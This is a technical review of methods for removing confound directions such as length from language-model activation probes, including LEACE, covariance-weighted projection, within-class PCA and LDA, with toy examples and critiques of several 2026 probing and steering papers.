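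LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit it. Even on that data, equal group means do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. AUROC compares ranks, so it can differ from 0.5 when two groups have the same mean but one is skewed.

### Confounds that correlate with the concept

Suppose most long texts are positive. We could require long and short texts to have the same average score overall, or the same average score within each class. He et al. prove that no linear score that separates the class means can meet both requirements when the concept and the confound are correlated.

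In the example, removing the median-split direction gives long and short texts the same average score overall, but it also removes enough of the concept to lower AUROC to 0.80. Removing the length axis, which the crossed formula recovers, makes the averages equal within each class and gives an AUROC of 0.92. Long texts still score higher overall because more of them are positive. Equality within classes is usually the better target for testing whether a concept direction relies on length.

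Removing a confound that correlates with the concept can lower accuracy on the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to try to remove dialect from a network that classified the sentiment of tweets, then retrained its last layer. They trained each INLP classifier on tweets from a single sentiment class, to make dialect hard for a linear classifier to detect within each class. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, sentiment accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67. That is well below the 0.75 that remained in the unrelated case, which suggests that the removal took out sentiment information along with dialect.

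Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender can be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable within a single profession, such as nursing. When Belrose and colleagues later erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between women and men in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158.

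He and colleagues modified LEACE to remove the differences associated with the confound within each class. Their version, TC-LEACE, computes the covariance between the activations and the confound separately in each of the two classes and removes both covariances, which takes at most two dimensions. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the concept and a chest tube as the confound. About 88 percent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. With TC-LEACE, a linear classifier for collapsed lungs regained most of the performance it had lost with LEACE. Within each diagnosis, tubes were about as detectable after TC-LEACE as after LEACE, with the difference falling within a margin that He and colleagues had set in advance.

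### How the choice of estimator affects removal

The BERT experiments by Naowarat and colleagues, described in the first section, are part of a comparison of five ways to estimate a concept subspace. They measure how accurately a linear probe reads the concept inside the subspace (retention) and outside it (leakage). They also measure how poorly a probe reads a second concept inside the subspace (purity), and how poorly it does so once the subspace is removed (interference). High retention with low leakage means the subspace contains most of the information a linear probe can use to read the concept.

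Their second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model, with 39 phones (speech sounds) and 40 speakers as the concepts. They estimated each subspace on one set of recordings, trained the probes on another and tested them on a third. The speakers in the first set did not appear in the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Estimator | What spans the subspace | Phones: retention | Phones: leakage | Speakers: retention | Speakers: leakage |
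|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Classifier weights | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Directions with most variance between classes relative to variance within them | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Centroid PCA | Principal components of the class means | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Covariance | Covariances between activations and labels | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 |
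| LEACE | The covariance method with whitening | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Random baseline | Random directions | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 |

With the full activations, the probes scored 87.8 percent on phones and 79.9 percent on speakers. Guessing the most common label gave 7.8 and 2.7 percent.

Removing the logistic-regression subspace barely affected the phone probe, although that subspace alone identified phones almost as well as the full activations did. Classifier weights are therefore a poor choice for the matrix C, and differences of means are much better. LEACE has nearly the same retention as linear discriminant analysis and the same leakage as the covariance method. This follows from its formula, which measures the confound with a whitened direction, as discriminant analysis does, but subtracts along the difference of means.

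Speakers were harder to remove because the subspace had to work for people whose voices were not used to estimate it. Removing a 40-dimensional subspace, estimated with LEACE from 1,172 speakers, lowered leakage only to 39.7 percent. With 500 dimensions, leakage fell to 6.9 percent, but the removed subspace also held much of the phone information, and a probe could identify phones in it with an error rate of 30.2 percent. Removing it raised the phone error rate in what remained from 12.2 to 17.1 percent. Topic and authorship may pose the same difficulty in text, since new data will contain topics and authors that were not used to estimate the confound directions.

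### Isolating the factors behind jealousy

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used joint removal to separate two factors that psychologists link to jealousy: the other person's superiority and the relevance of the contest to one's self-image. They added the day of the week (Tuesday or Thursday) as a placebo, which should not matter.

For jealousy and for each of these three factors, a language model wrote 200 pairs of short scenarios that differed only in that respect, and two researchers checked them. Shou and Guan then computed a difference-of-means direction in each of eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using only the pairs that that model judged correctly. In the middle and late layers, the directions for the psychological factors ordered held-out pairs correctly nearly 100 percent of the time.

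They isolated what they call a factor's "unique effect" by removing the part of its direction that lies in the plane spanned by the other two. For relevance, that plane is spanned by the superiority and weekday directions. They then scored a separate set of scenarios that combined the factors in different ways, and used linear regression to predict each scenario's jealousy score from its three factor scores. Relevance and superiority had strong positive weights in the middle and late layers of all eight models, while the weight on weekday stayed near zero. The weight on relevance increased relative to the weight on superiority in later layers.

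The near-zero weekday weight is useful because it shows that the regression does not give substantial weight to every factor the models can represent. But the accuracies near 100 percent were measured before orthogonalization, and Shou and Guan give no matching figures for afterwards, so it is unclear how much orthogonalization changed the accuracies.

The regression's fit cannot show this either. The orthogonalized directions span the same space as the original three, so orthogonalizing changes the individual regression weights but not how well the three scores together predict jealousy.

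The word "unique" also needs qualifying, because each cleaned direction is perpendicular to the *original* directions of the other factors but not necessarily to their cleaned directions. If two factors' original directions have a cosine of 0.5, their cleaned directions have a cosine of −0.5. Even perpendicular directions can give correlated scores if the activations vary together along them. The regression adjusts for such correlations, but a comparison of single scores would not.

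### Fitting the projection on training data only

Estimating confound directions on all the data, including the test set, can push a probe below chance. Suppose someone projects out the difference between the average long text and the average short text, using every text. They then train a new difference-of-means probe for length on 80 percent of the texts and test it on the rest. Let a be the difference between long and short texts that remains in the training part, and b the one that remains in the test part. If both parts have the same mix of long and short texts, the projection has forced the overall difference to zero:

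0.8a + 0.2b = 0, so b = −4a

The probe's direction is a, and the long test texts differ from the short ones in the opposite direction, so they tend to score lower. With N long and N short texts, d dimensions and independent normal noise of equal variance in each dimension, the expected AUROC is about Φ(−2√(d/N)). That is 0.02 when N equals d, and only 0.42 when N is a hundred times d. The score does not reflect how the network represents length. A refitted probe for the concept can be biased in the same way if the classes largely coincide with the long and short groups.

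Reusing the fitting data can also make an erasure look perfect. He and colleagues note that a logistic-regression probe trained to its optimum on the data used to fit LEACE must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data. Because this is true by construction, it is not evidence about new texts. Naowarat and colleagues found that leakage fell to chance when they estimated the speaker subspace on the same data that trained the probe, compared with 54.4 percent when they estimated it from other speakers.

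A test that only edits the direction needs two sets of texts, one for estimating w and C and one for scoring. A test that refits the probe needs three, one each for estimating the projection, training the new probe and scoring. He et al. also kept all images from one patient in the same set.

Choices such as the layer and the number of directions to remove should not be based on the test set either. The set used to fit the projection should be large compared with the number of dimensions, d. For a confound that is strong relative to the noise, He and colleagues find that the squared difference LEACE leaves between group means on new data, measured after whitening, scales with d/n, where n is the number of fitting examples, so halving it takes about twice as many examples.

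## What survival or disappearance after orthogonalization shows

Suppose a sentiment direction still separates held-out positive and negative reviews after a researcher has removed a length direction from it. The original score was the sum of a part along the length direction and a part from the rest of the activation. The second part separates the classes on its own, so the original score didn't come entirely from the length direction. The remaining score may still depend on length, because one direction may not capture everything in the activations that varies with length. Confounds that the researcher didn't remove could also explain the separation.

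If AUROC falls to chance instead, the probe may have relied on length. But AUROC would also fall if the length direction contained part of the concept, or if so little of the probe direction remained that it was mostly noise. Refitting the probe helps with noise, but not if orthogonalization removed the concept along with length.

### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

Two directions u and v are geometrically orthogonal when u·v = 0. The scores x·u and x·v are statistically uncorrelated when their covariance, uᵀTv, is zero, where T is the total covariance of the activations x. The two conditions coincide only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction.

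In the three-coordinate example, orthogonalization leaves the concept axis, which is perpendicular to the length axis. Scores along the concept axis still have a correlation of 0.39 with length over the pooled data.

A covariance-weighted projection removes this correlation. For a probe direction w and a confound direction c, it is

w′ = w − [(wᵀTc) / (cᵀTc)] c

The fraction is the slope from regressing the probe's score on the confound's score, so the new score x·w′ is the residual of that regression. The regression needs only the two lists of scores, so there is no need to estimate the full matrix T, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions. With several confounds, one regresses the probe's score on all of their scores together.

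For the concept axis, the formula gives a slope of 2/13, which is the pooled covariance divided by the variance of length. The new direction is (1, −0.15, 0), and its AUROC is 0.81, down from 0.92. AUROC falls because positive texts are longer on average, so subtracting a multiple of length lowers their scores more than those of negative texts. The lower AUROC is worth accepting if the score must not favour long texts anywhere in the dataset, as with a filter intended for similar data.

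The within-class covariance W is a better choice than T for testing whether a direction relies on length. In the example, using W gives the same result as ordinary orthogonalization because concept and length don't covary within a class, but in real activations they often will. If their covariance within each class were 1.5, ordinary orthogonalization would still give the concept axis, and its score would correlate with length at 0.5 in each class. The projection weighted by W would give (1, −0.17, 0), whose score is uncorrelated with length within each class.

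In the original example, only the noise axis is both at a right angle to the length axis and uncorrelated with length in the pooled data, and it scores 0.5. He and colleagues proved the same conflict for group averages.

When the confound direction is a difference of group means, making the probe direction orthogonal to it equalizes only the groups' average scores. If a paper's argument depends on more than equal averages, the paper should report the correlation between the orthogonalized probe's scores and the confound itself, within each class and on held-out texts.

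### The causal inner product

The ordinary dot product is only one way to define a right angle. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that it has no special status in a language model. The model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for that word. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse of Aᵀ would change the angles between concept directions but leave all the next-word probabilities the same. We therefore can't use the model's predictions to determine which angles are right.

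Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, as with a word's gender and its language. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. If such concepts also vary independently across the vocabulary, one suitable choice is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

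where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over all words in the vocabulary.

This formula differs from the covariance-weighted projection in two ways. Σ comes from the model's vocabulary, so unlike T, it doesn't change when positive reviews happen to be longer in one dataset. The formula also uses an inverse, because Park and colleagues compare differences between vectors, while the projection compares weights that score activations. The inverse matters even in the small example, where the concept and length axes have an ordinary cosine of 0, but a cosine of 0.39 if T defines the inner product and −0.39 if T⁻¹ does.

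The causal inner product was derived for the final layer, but most probes read earlier layers, so a researcher who wants to use it as a control would first have to argue that the same geometry holds there. It is also defined so that separable concepts are at right angles. Finding those right angles shows that the formula with Σ works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the network represents the concepts separately.

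### Confound directions that contain the concept

Removing a badly estimated confound direction can reverse the sign of the concept component. Suppose someone in the example mistakes (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the length axis and removes it. The difference of means changes from (2, 4, 0) to (−0.64, 0.48, 0), and AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.61.

The cleaned direction's score of 0.61 comes entirely from length. The gap between the class means along this direction is 0.64, to which length contributes 1.92 and the concept −1.28. Among texts of equal length, AUROC is 0.08, so the direction nearly always ranks a positive text below a negative one. A reader could easily conclude from the score that a little of the concept survived, and refitting would not reveal the mistake, because the best probe on the edited activations also scores 0.61.

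Comparing texts of equal length catches the error at two points. Before the removal, the supposed length direction still predicts the concept in these texts, so it fails the earlier check for a confound direction. After the removal, an AUROC well below 0.5 for the cleaned direction shows that the concept has changed sign. Repeating the removal with confound directions estimated in different ways is also useful. If AUROC is 0.92 with one length direction and 0.61 with another, the result depends on the estimate, and a paper should report both values.

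Reporting the confound's AUROC beside the concept's makes over-removal easier to spot. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, report both for a happiness axis from which they removed a politeness axis. The axis's AUROC for happiness rose from 0.912 to 0.988, while its AUROC for politeness fell from 0.793 to 0.560. One would expect this if politeness had mostly added noise to the happiness score, as length does in the difference of means. Removing a politeness axis contaminated with happiness would probably have lowered the happiness AUROC. The final politeness AUROC is slightly above chance, so the cleaned axis may still track politeness weakly.

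Sometimes the overlap between two directions is real, as may be true of Klein's directions for service and food. Researchers then cannot tell from the data which concept the shared part belongs to. They can report the result with and without the shared part, but calling the remainder the "true" concept direction would be a mistake.

### Information left after removing one direction

Word-vector researchers learned early that removing a direction does not necessarily remove the concept. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and projected it out of words that should be neutral. The paper measured bias as the projection onto that same direction, so by this measure those words had no bias left.

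In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the rest of the vector still encoded gender bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before the removal, and clustered their edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy. For example, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "woman", but its bias could still be identified because it lay close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

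Radwan and colleagues found the same thing in Qwen3-4B, a modern language model. They wrote a short story for each of nine emotions and generated 50 paraphrases of each story. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and took the first principal component of these averages. This valence axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, although they used no sentiment labels to construct it.

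They then projected the axis out of the activations and refitted a logistic-regression probe for sentiment. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.907. Although the axis could classify reviews fairly well on its own, removing it barely affected the probe because other directions carried the same information.

The drop was 9.8 standard deviations larger than the average drop from removing one of 20 random directions, so the axis is unlikely to be arbitrary. But that gap is a poor measure of how much sentiment lies along the axis, because removing a random direction has almost no effect and even a loss of 0.002 stands out. Radwan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the axis carries some sentiment information but is not the only direction that does. Their figures for supervised logistic regression on this benchmark range from 0.837 to 0.951 across experiments, so the comparison before and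 after removal is more informative than the absolute level.

Suppose that valence had been the confound, and a researcher had removed this axis from a probe for sarcasm. If the probe still worked, that wouldn't show that it didn't depend on valence, because almost all the linearly readable information about valence would still be available to a refitted probe. Editing a fixed direction has a similar weakness, because the part that remains can pick up valence from other directions.

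The problem is worse when the confound direction comes from different material. Radwan and colleagues built valence axes from stories in several languages. The English and French axes had a cosine of only 0.16, so removing the English axis from the French one would leave 97 percent of its squared length. Their toxicity axis, built from generated stories, reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on real toxic comments. They suggest that toxicity may need several dimensions, or that the stories were too mild. Either way, projecting out that axis would be a poor control for toxicity.

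After orthogonalization, a researcher can check how much of the confound remains by training a new probe for it on the edited activations and reporting that probe's held-out AUROC beside the concept's. If the new probe still predicts the confound well, methods such as LEACE remove more of the linear information about it. The researcher should also test the concept score among texts with nearly the same value of the confound. This comparison doesn't depend on having found all the confound's directions, so it is better evidence than the result after orthogonalization when the two disagree.

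### Nonlinear traces and unlisted confounds

Even a perfect linear removal can leave a score that depends on the confound. Suppose long and short texts are equally common and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 2 for long texts and 1 for short ones. The score's AUROC for distinguishing long texts from short ones is then 0.5. Among texts that score above 2, however, long ones outnumber short ones by about seven to one, so using the score to pick out extreme cases would mostly select long texts.

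This kind of dependence is visible in the full distribution of scores in each group, but not in the averages. A small neural network trained to predict the confound from the edited activations can find more complicated traces. If it succeeds, the activations still contain information about the confound, though a linear concept probe may not rely on it.

Orthogonalization tests only the confounds that researchers list. Radwan and colleagues applied their nine-story method to 20 concepts, including fear, sarcasm and urgency. The axes separated texts for their own concepts with an average AUROC of 0.97, but also separated texts for the other concepts with an average of 0.83. The 0.83 is somewhat inflated because they chose the better orientation of each axis, which turns any value below 0.5 into one above it. Even so, an axis orthogonalized against politeness could still overlap substantially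 with many of the remaining concepts.

Researchers can test for some confounds without identifying them first by removing the concept from the texts and keeping the rest of the construction. Radwan and colleagues replaced every content word in their emotion stories with an invented word, kept the grammar and function words, and built the valence axis again. Its AUROC on film reviews fell to about 0.52, so sentence structure and the story template cannot explain the original axis. Topic could still explain it, because replacing the content words removes topic along with emotion.

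Testing a probe on new material helps rule out a suspected confound only if the confound changes too. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six states, such as evaluation awareness and perceived risk. To create each state, they put one of two framings before a question, for instance that the answer will be scored or that a friend is asking casually. In the Qwen family, the probes transferred from mathematics and general-knowledge questions to short factual ones with a mean accuracy of 81 percent, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against task-specific shortcuts. The result does count against reliance on the question's subject or format. But they reused the same framing templates, so a probe that recognized the templates' wording would also have passed. In one model, the probe for computational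 effort was perfectly accurate at the first layer, which fits recognition of wording at least as well as it fits an internal state.

### Small cosines between concept directions

In thousands of dimensions, a small cosine between two concept directions is weak evidence that a network represents the concepts separately, though researchers often cite it as such. The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.02 therefore hardly distinguishes two concept directions from an arbitrary pair. Estimation noise also pushes measured cosines towards zero. A cosine of 0.25 is 16 times the typical random value in that space, so it is better evidence of overlap than of independence.

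The result also depends on the kind of direction. Suppose contrast A shifts the activations by (3, 1, 0) and contrast B by (3, 0, 1). The first coordinate represents something the two contrasts share, such as a formal tone, while the second is specific to A and the third to B. Within each class, the coordinates are independent, with variances 9, 1 and 1.

| Direction for A | Cosine with the same kind of direction for B | AUROC on contrast A | AUROC on contrast B |
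|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Best linear probe, (1/3, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The differences of means are almost parallel, but the probes computed from the same activations are almost perpendicular. The probes put little weight on the shared coordinate because it is noisy. That weight is still enough for their scores to correlate at 0.5 within a class, and for the probe for A to separate contrast B with an AUROC of 0.69. Scoring each contrast with the other's probe tests separation more directly than the cosine does.

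Something like this may explain the geometry that Li and colleagues report. Across five models, the cosines between their six probe directions averaged less than 0.06 in absolute value, with a maximum of 0.25, although they give the maximum as below 0.16 in their summary. They infer that the six states are structurally independent. But in their PCA of the differences of means for the six states, the first component accounted for 68 to 97 percent of the variance.

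They attribute this shared component to a signal that the prompt has been modified, and argue that the probes isolate what is specific to each state. That explanation is doubtful because both prompts in a pair contain a framing, so a general signal of modification should largely cancel in the subtraction. The positive framings may instead share a tone, since several ask for precision or brevity. One contrast could also dominate the PCA by itself if its difference of means is much larger than the rest. The pairwise cosines of the differences of means would help distinguish these possibilities.

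The cosines are also harder to interpret because the probes come from different layers. Li and colleagues took each probe from the layer where it was most accurate. In Qwen3-14B, most of the probes came from layers 4 to 6, but the one for the audience's expertise came from layer 18. Even a single concept can change direction between layers. For example, the valence axis of Radwan and colleagues had a cosine of only 0.291 between the input layer and the final layer.

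Li and colleagues also added all six directions to the activations at once while the model answered 16 factual questions. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, five of the six behavioural scores moved as predicted. If each score were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, five or more would match the predictions about 11 percent of the time. The experiment also cannot show which direction moved which score, so it is weak evidence that the six directions work independently.

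### Detecting a value and steering towards it

Two directions for the same concept can also be almost perpendicular. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, studied four values that come up in discussions of climate change: accuracy, economics and technology, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. They trained logistic-regression probes to detect whether a question involved each value. They also built a steering direction for each value by subtracting the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under a prompt to adopt a persona with that value. They add these steering directions to the activations to change the model's answers.

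In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between directions for different values were below 0.20 for the probes and between 0.70 and 0.85 for the steering directions. The probe and the steering direction for the same value had a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.09. A simpler explanation than separate concepts is that the two directions come from different estimators and different contrasts, one between kinds of question and the other between kinds of prompt. If small cosines implied separate concepts, the model would have to represent social justice as one concept when reading a question and another when answering it.

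Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it, but their results don't support their further claim that the probe directions are causally inert. They had a language model judge whether steering made an answer emphasize the intended value more than an unsteered answer did, and subtracted the average result for the other three values. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the probe directions steered about as well as the directions built for steering, with net effects of 5.8 and 5.9 percentage points respectively.

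The study also tests what orthogonalized directions do to behaviour. Let the columns of D be the four steering directions, scaled to length one, and let G = DᵀD be the matrix of their cosines. If w lists how much of each value a user wants, adding Dw also moves the activations along the values that the user didn't ask for. Pan and colleagues add DG⁻¹w instead. The resulting change has a dot product of exactly wⱼ with each direction dⱼ, because

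Dᵀ(DG⁻¹w) = GG⁻¹w = w

Each column of DG⁻¹ is, up to scale, one steering direction with its component in the span of the other three removed. If all the pairwise cosines were 0.8, only 26 percent of each direction's squared length would remain.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from the unintended values, whose average fell from 49.4 to 42.9 percent, where 50 percent means no change in emphasis. The figure for the intended value rose only from 55.2 to 56.8 percent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the net effect rose less, from 1.0 to 3.4 points on 100 questions.

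The average hides a failure for one value, future generations. With the corrected direction, judges found more emphasis on that value in 48.8 percent of comparisons, so the direction no longer had the intended effect. Its net effect was still positive, at 2.7 points, because emphasis on the other values fell further. The correction may have removed too much of the direction, or the direction may have carried little of the value to begin with. A net score alone would not reveal either problem, so papers should also report the effect on the intended concept.

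### Cosines measured after orthogonalization

Cosines between directions aren't evidence about a network if the researcher has already set them close to zero. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure to them. The largest absolute cosine afterwards was 0.069, which they present as confirmation that orthogonality is "a property of the model's representational geometry" and not an artefact of processing.

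The inference doesn't hold, because Gram–Schmidt produces perpendicular directions from any set of linearly independent vectors. Even four directions with pairwise cosines of 0.9 would become perpendicular. Evidence about the model would have to come from the cosines before orthogonalization, which the paper doesn't report, even in its appendices.

The figure of 0.069 is puzzling. If the comparison used the output of Gram–Schmidt at a single layer, every cosine should be zero apart from rounding error. The figure is also about three times the typical cosine of random vectors in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The comparison may have mixed layers, since Palit and colleagues study the four concepts at layers 22, 21, 15 and 14.

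This mistake doesn't undermine the paper's main experiments, which trace the components that contribute to a probe's score, because Palit and colleagues state that they used the raw difference of means for those. Their tracing results also show why a right angle between two directions would not establish separate processing. One first-layer feature was among the strongest predictors of both the toxicity score and the sentiment score, and directions that are perpendicular at a late layer can still depend on the same earlier computation.

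## Running PCA inside the classes of the concept

Unlike orthogonalization, PCA within the classes of the concept doesn't need a list of confounds. It finds the directions along which texts of the same class differ most, and the researcher then measures how much of the difference of means lies along them. For example, positive and negative reviews may both vary greatly in length. If the difference of means lies mostly along that variation, length may account for much of the separation between the classes.

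This reasoning assumes that whatever varies most inside a class is something other than the concept. That is plausible for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, but much less so for sentiment, because positive reviews range from mild approval to delight.

### Steps

1. Using the training texts, subtract from each activation the mean of its own class.
2. Pool the results and run PCA on them. The components v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of the within-class covariance W, in decreasing order of their variances e₁, e₂ and so on.
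3. For each leading component, compute (δ·vₖ)² / ‖δ‖², the share of the squared length of the difference of means δ that lies along it.
4. Project the top component, or the top few, out of every activation and refit the direction.
5. Compute the cosine between the new direction and the old one, and score both on held-out texts.

Subtracting the class means removes the gap between the averages, but texts within each class can still vary along δ. The components therefore may not be perpendicular to δ, and step 3 measures how much they overlap with it.

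For a difference of means, the cosine in step 5 adds nothing to step 3. Removing one component changes δ to δ′ = δ − (δ·v₁)v₁, so

cos(δ, δ′) = √(1 − share of δ along v₁)

A cosine of 0.80, for example, means that 36 percent of δ's squared length lay along v₁. The cosine measures how much of δ was removed, but not whether the removed part was a confound. To check that, researchers can correlate the scores along v₁ with text length and other measurable properties within each class, and read the texts with the highest and lowest scores.

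Removing many components also risks overfitting. When activations have more dimensions than there are texts, as they often do, projecting out every within-class component usually leaves a direction along which all training texts in the same class have exactly the same score. This direction separates the training set perfectly even if it represents nothing of interest, so only its held-out score is informative.

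### Two examples with opposite results

In the three-coordinate example, the top within-class component is the length axis, which accounts for 82 percent of the within-class variance. Removing it from the difference of means, (2, 4, 0), leaves the concept axis. Orthogonalizing against length gave the same result but required measuring length.

If we swap the variances of the concept and length, the concept varies most inside each class, as graded sentiment might. The class means and their difference stay the same, but the top component is now the concept axis. Removing it from the difference leaves (0, 4, 0), which is pure length.

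| | Length varies most | Concept varies most |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variances | 1, 9, 1 | 9, 1, 1 |
| Direction after removal | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Cosine with the original direction | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| AUROC before removal | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| AUROC after removal | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| AUROC after removal, texts of equal length | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A direction can therefore keep a high cosine with the original even when it no longer captures the concept. In the second case, the cosine stays high and the AUROC rises, yet no part of the concept remains. This loss is visible only when comparing texts of equal length.

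A low cosine is ambiguous too, because sampling noise can cause one. With n texts per class, the noise in δ has covariance 2W/n, so it is largest along the components that this procedure removes. If the classes did not differ, about e₁ / (e₁ + e₂ + …) of the squared norm of the estimated difference would lie along v₁. In the first example, that share is 82 percent, which gives a cosine of about 0.43, close to the 0.45 that the confound produced. Split-half agreement distinguishes the two cases, because a real difference in length between the classes would appear in both halves of the data and noise would not.

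### A forum study of the top component

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a single-author forum post from April 2026, uses the top within-class component to choose between two directions. It studies sycophancy and refusal in four model families to find directions whose ablation changes the behaviour. A later section covers the limits of this ablation test.

The author computed a difference of means, removed the top within-class component from the activations, and computed the difference again. The post calls this "whitening", but whitening rescales every direction to the same variance, while this step only removes one direction.

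The cosine between the two differences ranged from 0.12 to 1.00. The post's procedure keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and otherwise uses the new one. It then ablates the chosen direction and raises an alarm unless the confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. Over 22 test cases, the procedure found 17 usable directions and raised 5 alarms. The author counts all 22 outcomes as correct.

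Sycophancy in Llama-3 was one of the cases with a cosine of 1.00. Ablating the difference of means reduced sycophancy, while ablating a direction from logistic regression had no clear effect. A cosine that rounds to 1.00 shows only that at most about 1 percent of the direction's squared length lay along one component, which does not establish that the case is "confound-free", as the post calls it.

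A confound that is nearly constant inside each class would not show up in that component. Suppose all the sycophantic replies came from one prompt template and all the other replies came from a second. The template would not vary inside either class, so PCA within classes could not detect it. The evaluation-awareness prompts that Noël examined were close to this case, since their classes differed in format and source.

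For refusal, the cosine depended heavily on the model. The author chose the threshold of 0.80 from the same data because no cosines fell between 0.55 and 0.92. Any threshold in that range would have made the same 22 choices, so the data cannot show which one is best. The author says they are least confident in the claim that the threshold transfers to other behaviours.

The count of 17 and 5 is also weak evidence about the cosine, because the cosine only selects which of two directions to test, and the ablation test determines whether that direction is usable. A researcher who can run a second ablation could test both directions and skip the threshold, as long as the final result comes from data not used to choose between them.

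The post has two smaller problems. It says that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists one difference of means at 0.49. It also says that the difference of means is the best classifier when both classes have the same covariance. For normally distributed classes, this is true only if the variance is also equal in all directions or the difference of means lies along a principal component of the shared covariance. In the three-coordinate example, the classes have identical covariances, but the best probe still outscores the difference of means.

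### Testing the threshold

The rule works in the first example. The cosine of 0.45 is below 0.80, so the rule picks (2, 0, 0), the concept axis. In the second, the cosine is 0.89, so the rule keeps (2, 4, 0). This avoids the pure length direction, but only a fifth of the vector's squared norm lies along the concept axis, and it would count as "confound-light" in the post's terms.

The failure is worse if the gaps between the class means are swapped as well as the variances. The difference of means is then (4, 2, 0), which lies mostly along the concept axis. The top component is again the concept axis, and removing it leaves (0, 2, 0). Since the cosine between the two directions is 0.45, the rule replaces a fairly good direction with one that measures only length, and the AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.92.

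These numbers are identical to those in the first example because only the names "concept" and "length" have been swapped. No statistic that uses only the activations and the class labels can distinguish the two cases. A researcher needs other information, such as the measured length of each text or, for graded sentiment, the star rating of each review within its class. The next section covers another option, running PCA inside groups of texts that share a value of the confound.

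The rule can also choose the wrong direction when there is no confound, as in a case that *The Geometry of Truth* describes. Suppose true and false statements differ on average only along a truth direction, (1, 0, 0), and another feature varies independently of truth along (0.8, 0.6, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0, 0), which points along truth. If the other feature has the largest variance, removing it changes the direction to (0.72, −0.96, 0), which has a cosine of 0.60 with the original. The rule would choose this new direction, which may classify statements better because the other feature no longer adds noise, but which no longer points along truth.

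### Linear discriminant analysis and whitening

Deleting a within-class component sets the part of δ along it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead uses the direction W⁻¹δ, which divides the part of δ along each component by that component's variance, so noisier components get less weight.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses this correction in what it calls mass-mean probing. It takes the difference of means as the truth direction, and applies the inverse covariance when the probe has to classify data whose covariance is known. It justifies starting from the difference of means with the case above, where the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature.

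W has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did to construct a continuous family of directions:

w(λ) = (W + λI)⁻¹δ, rescaled to length one

A very large λ gives the difference of means. A λ close to zero gives LDA if W is invertible. If W is singular, a λ close to zero gives the part of δ outside the within-class variation, which is the same as removing every within-class component. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

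The table applies each method to the two three-coordinate examples and gives the cosine of the result with the concept axis.

| Method | Length varies most | Concept varies most |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Regularized LDA, λ = τ | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| LDA | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Deleting the top component | 1.00 | 0.00 |

LDA and deletion both fail in the second example because they reduce the weight on whatever varies most inside the classes. Regularization limits the damage but also limits the improvement in the first example.

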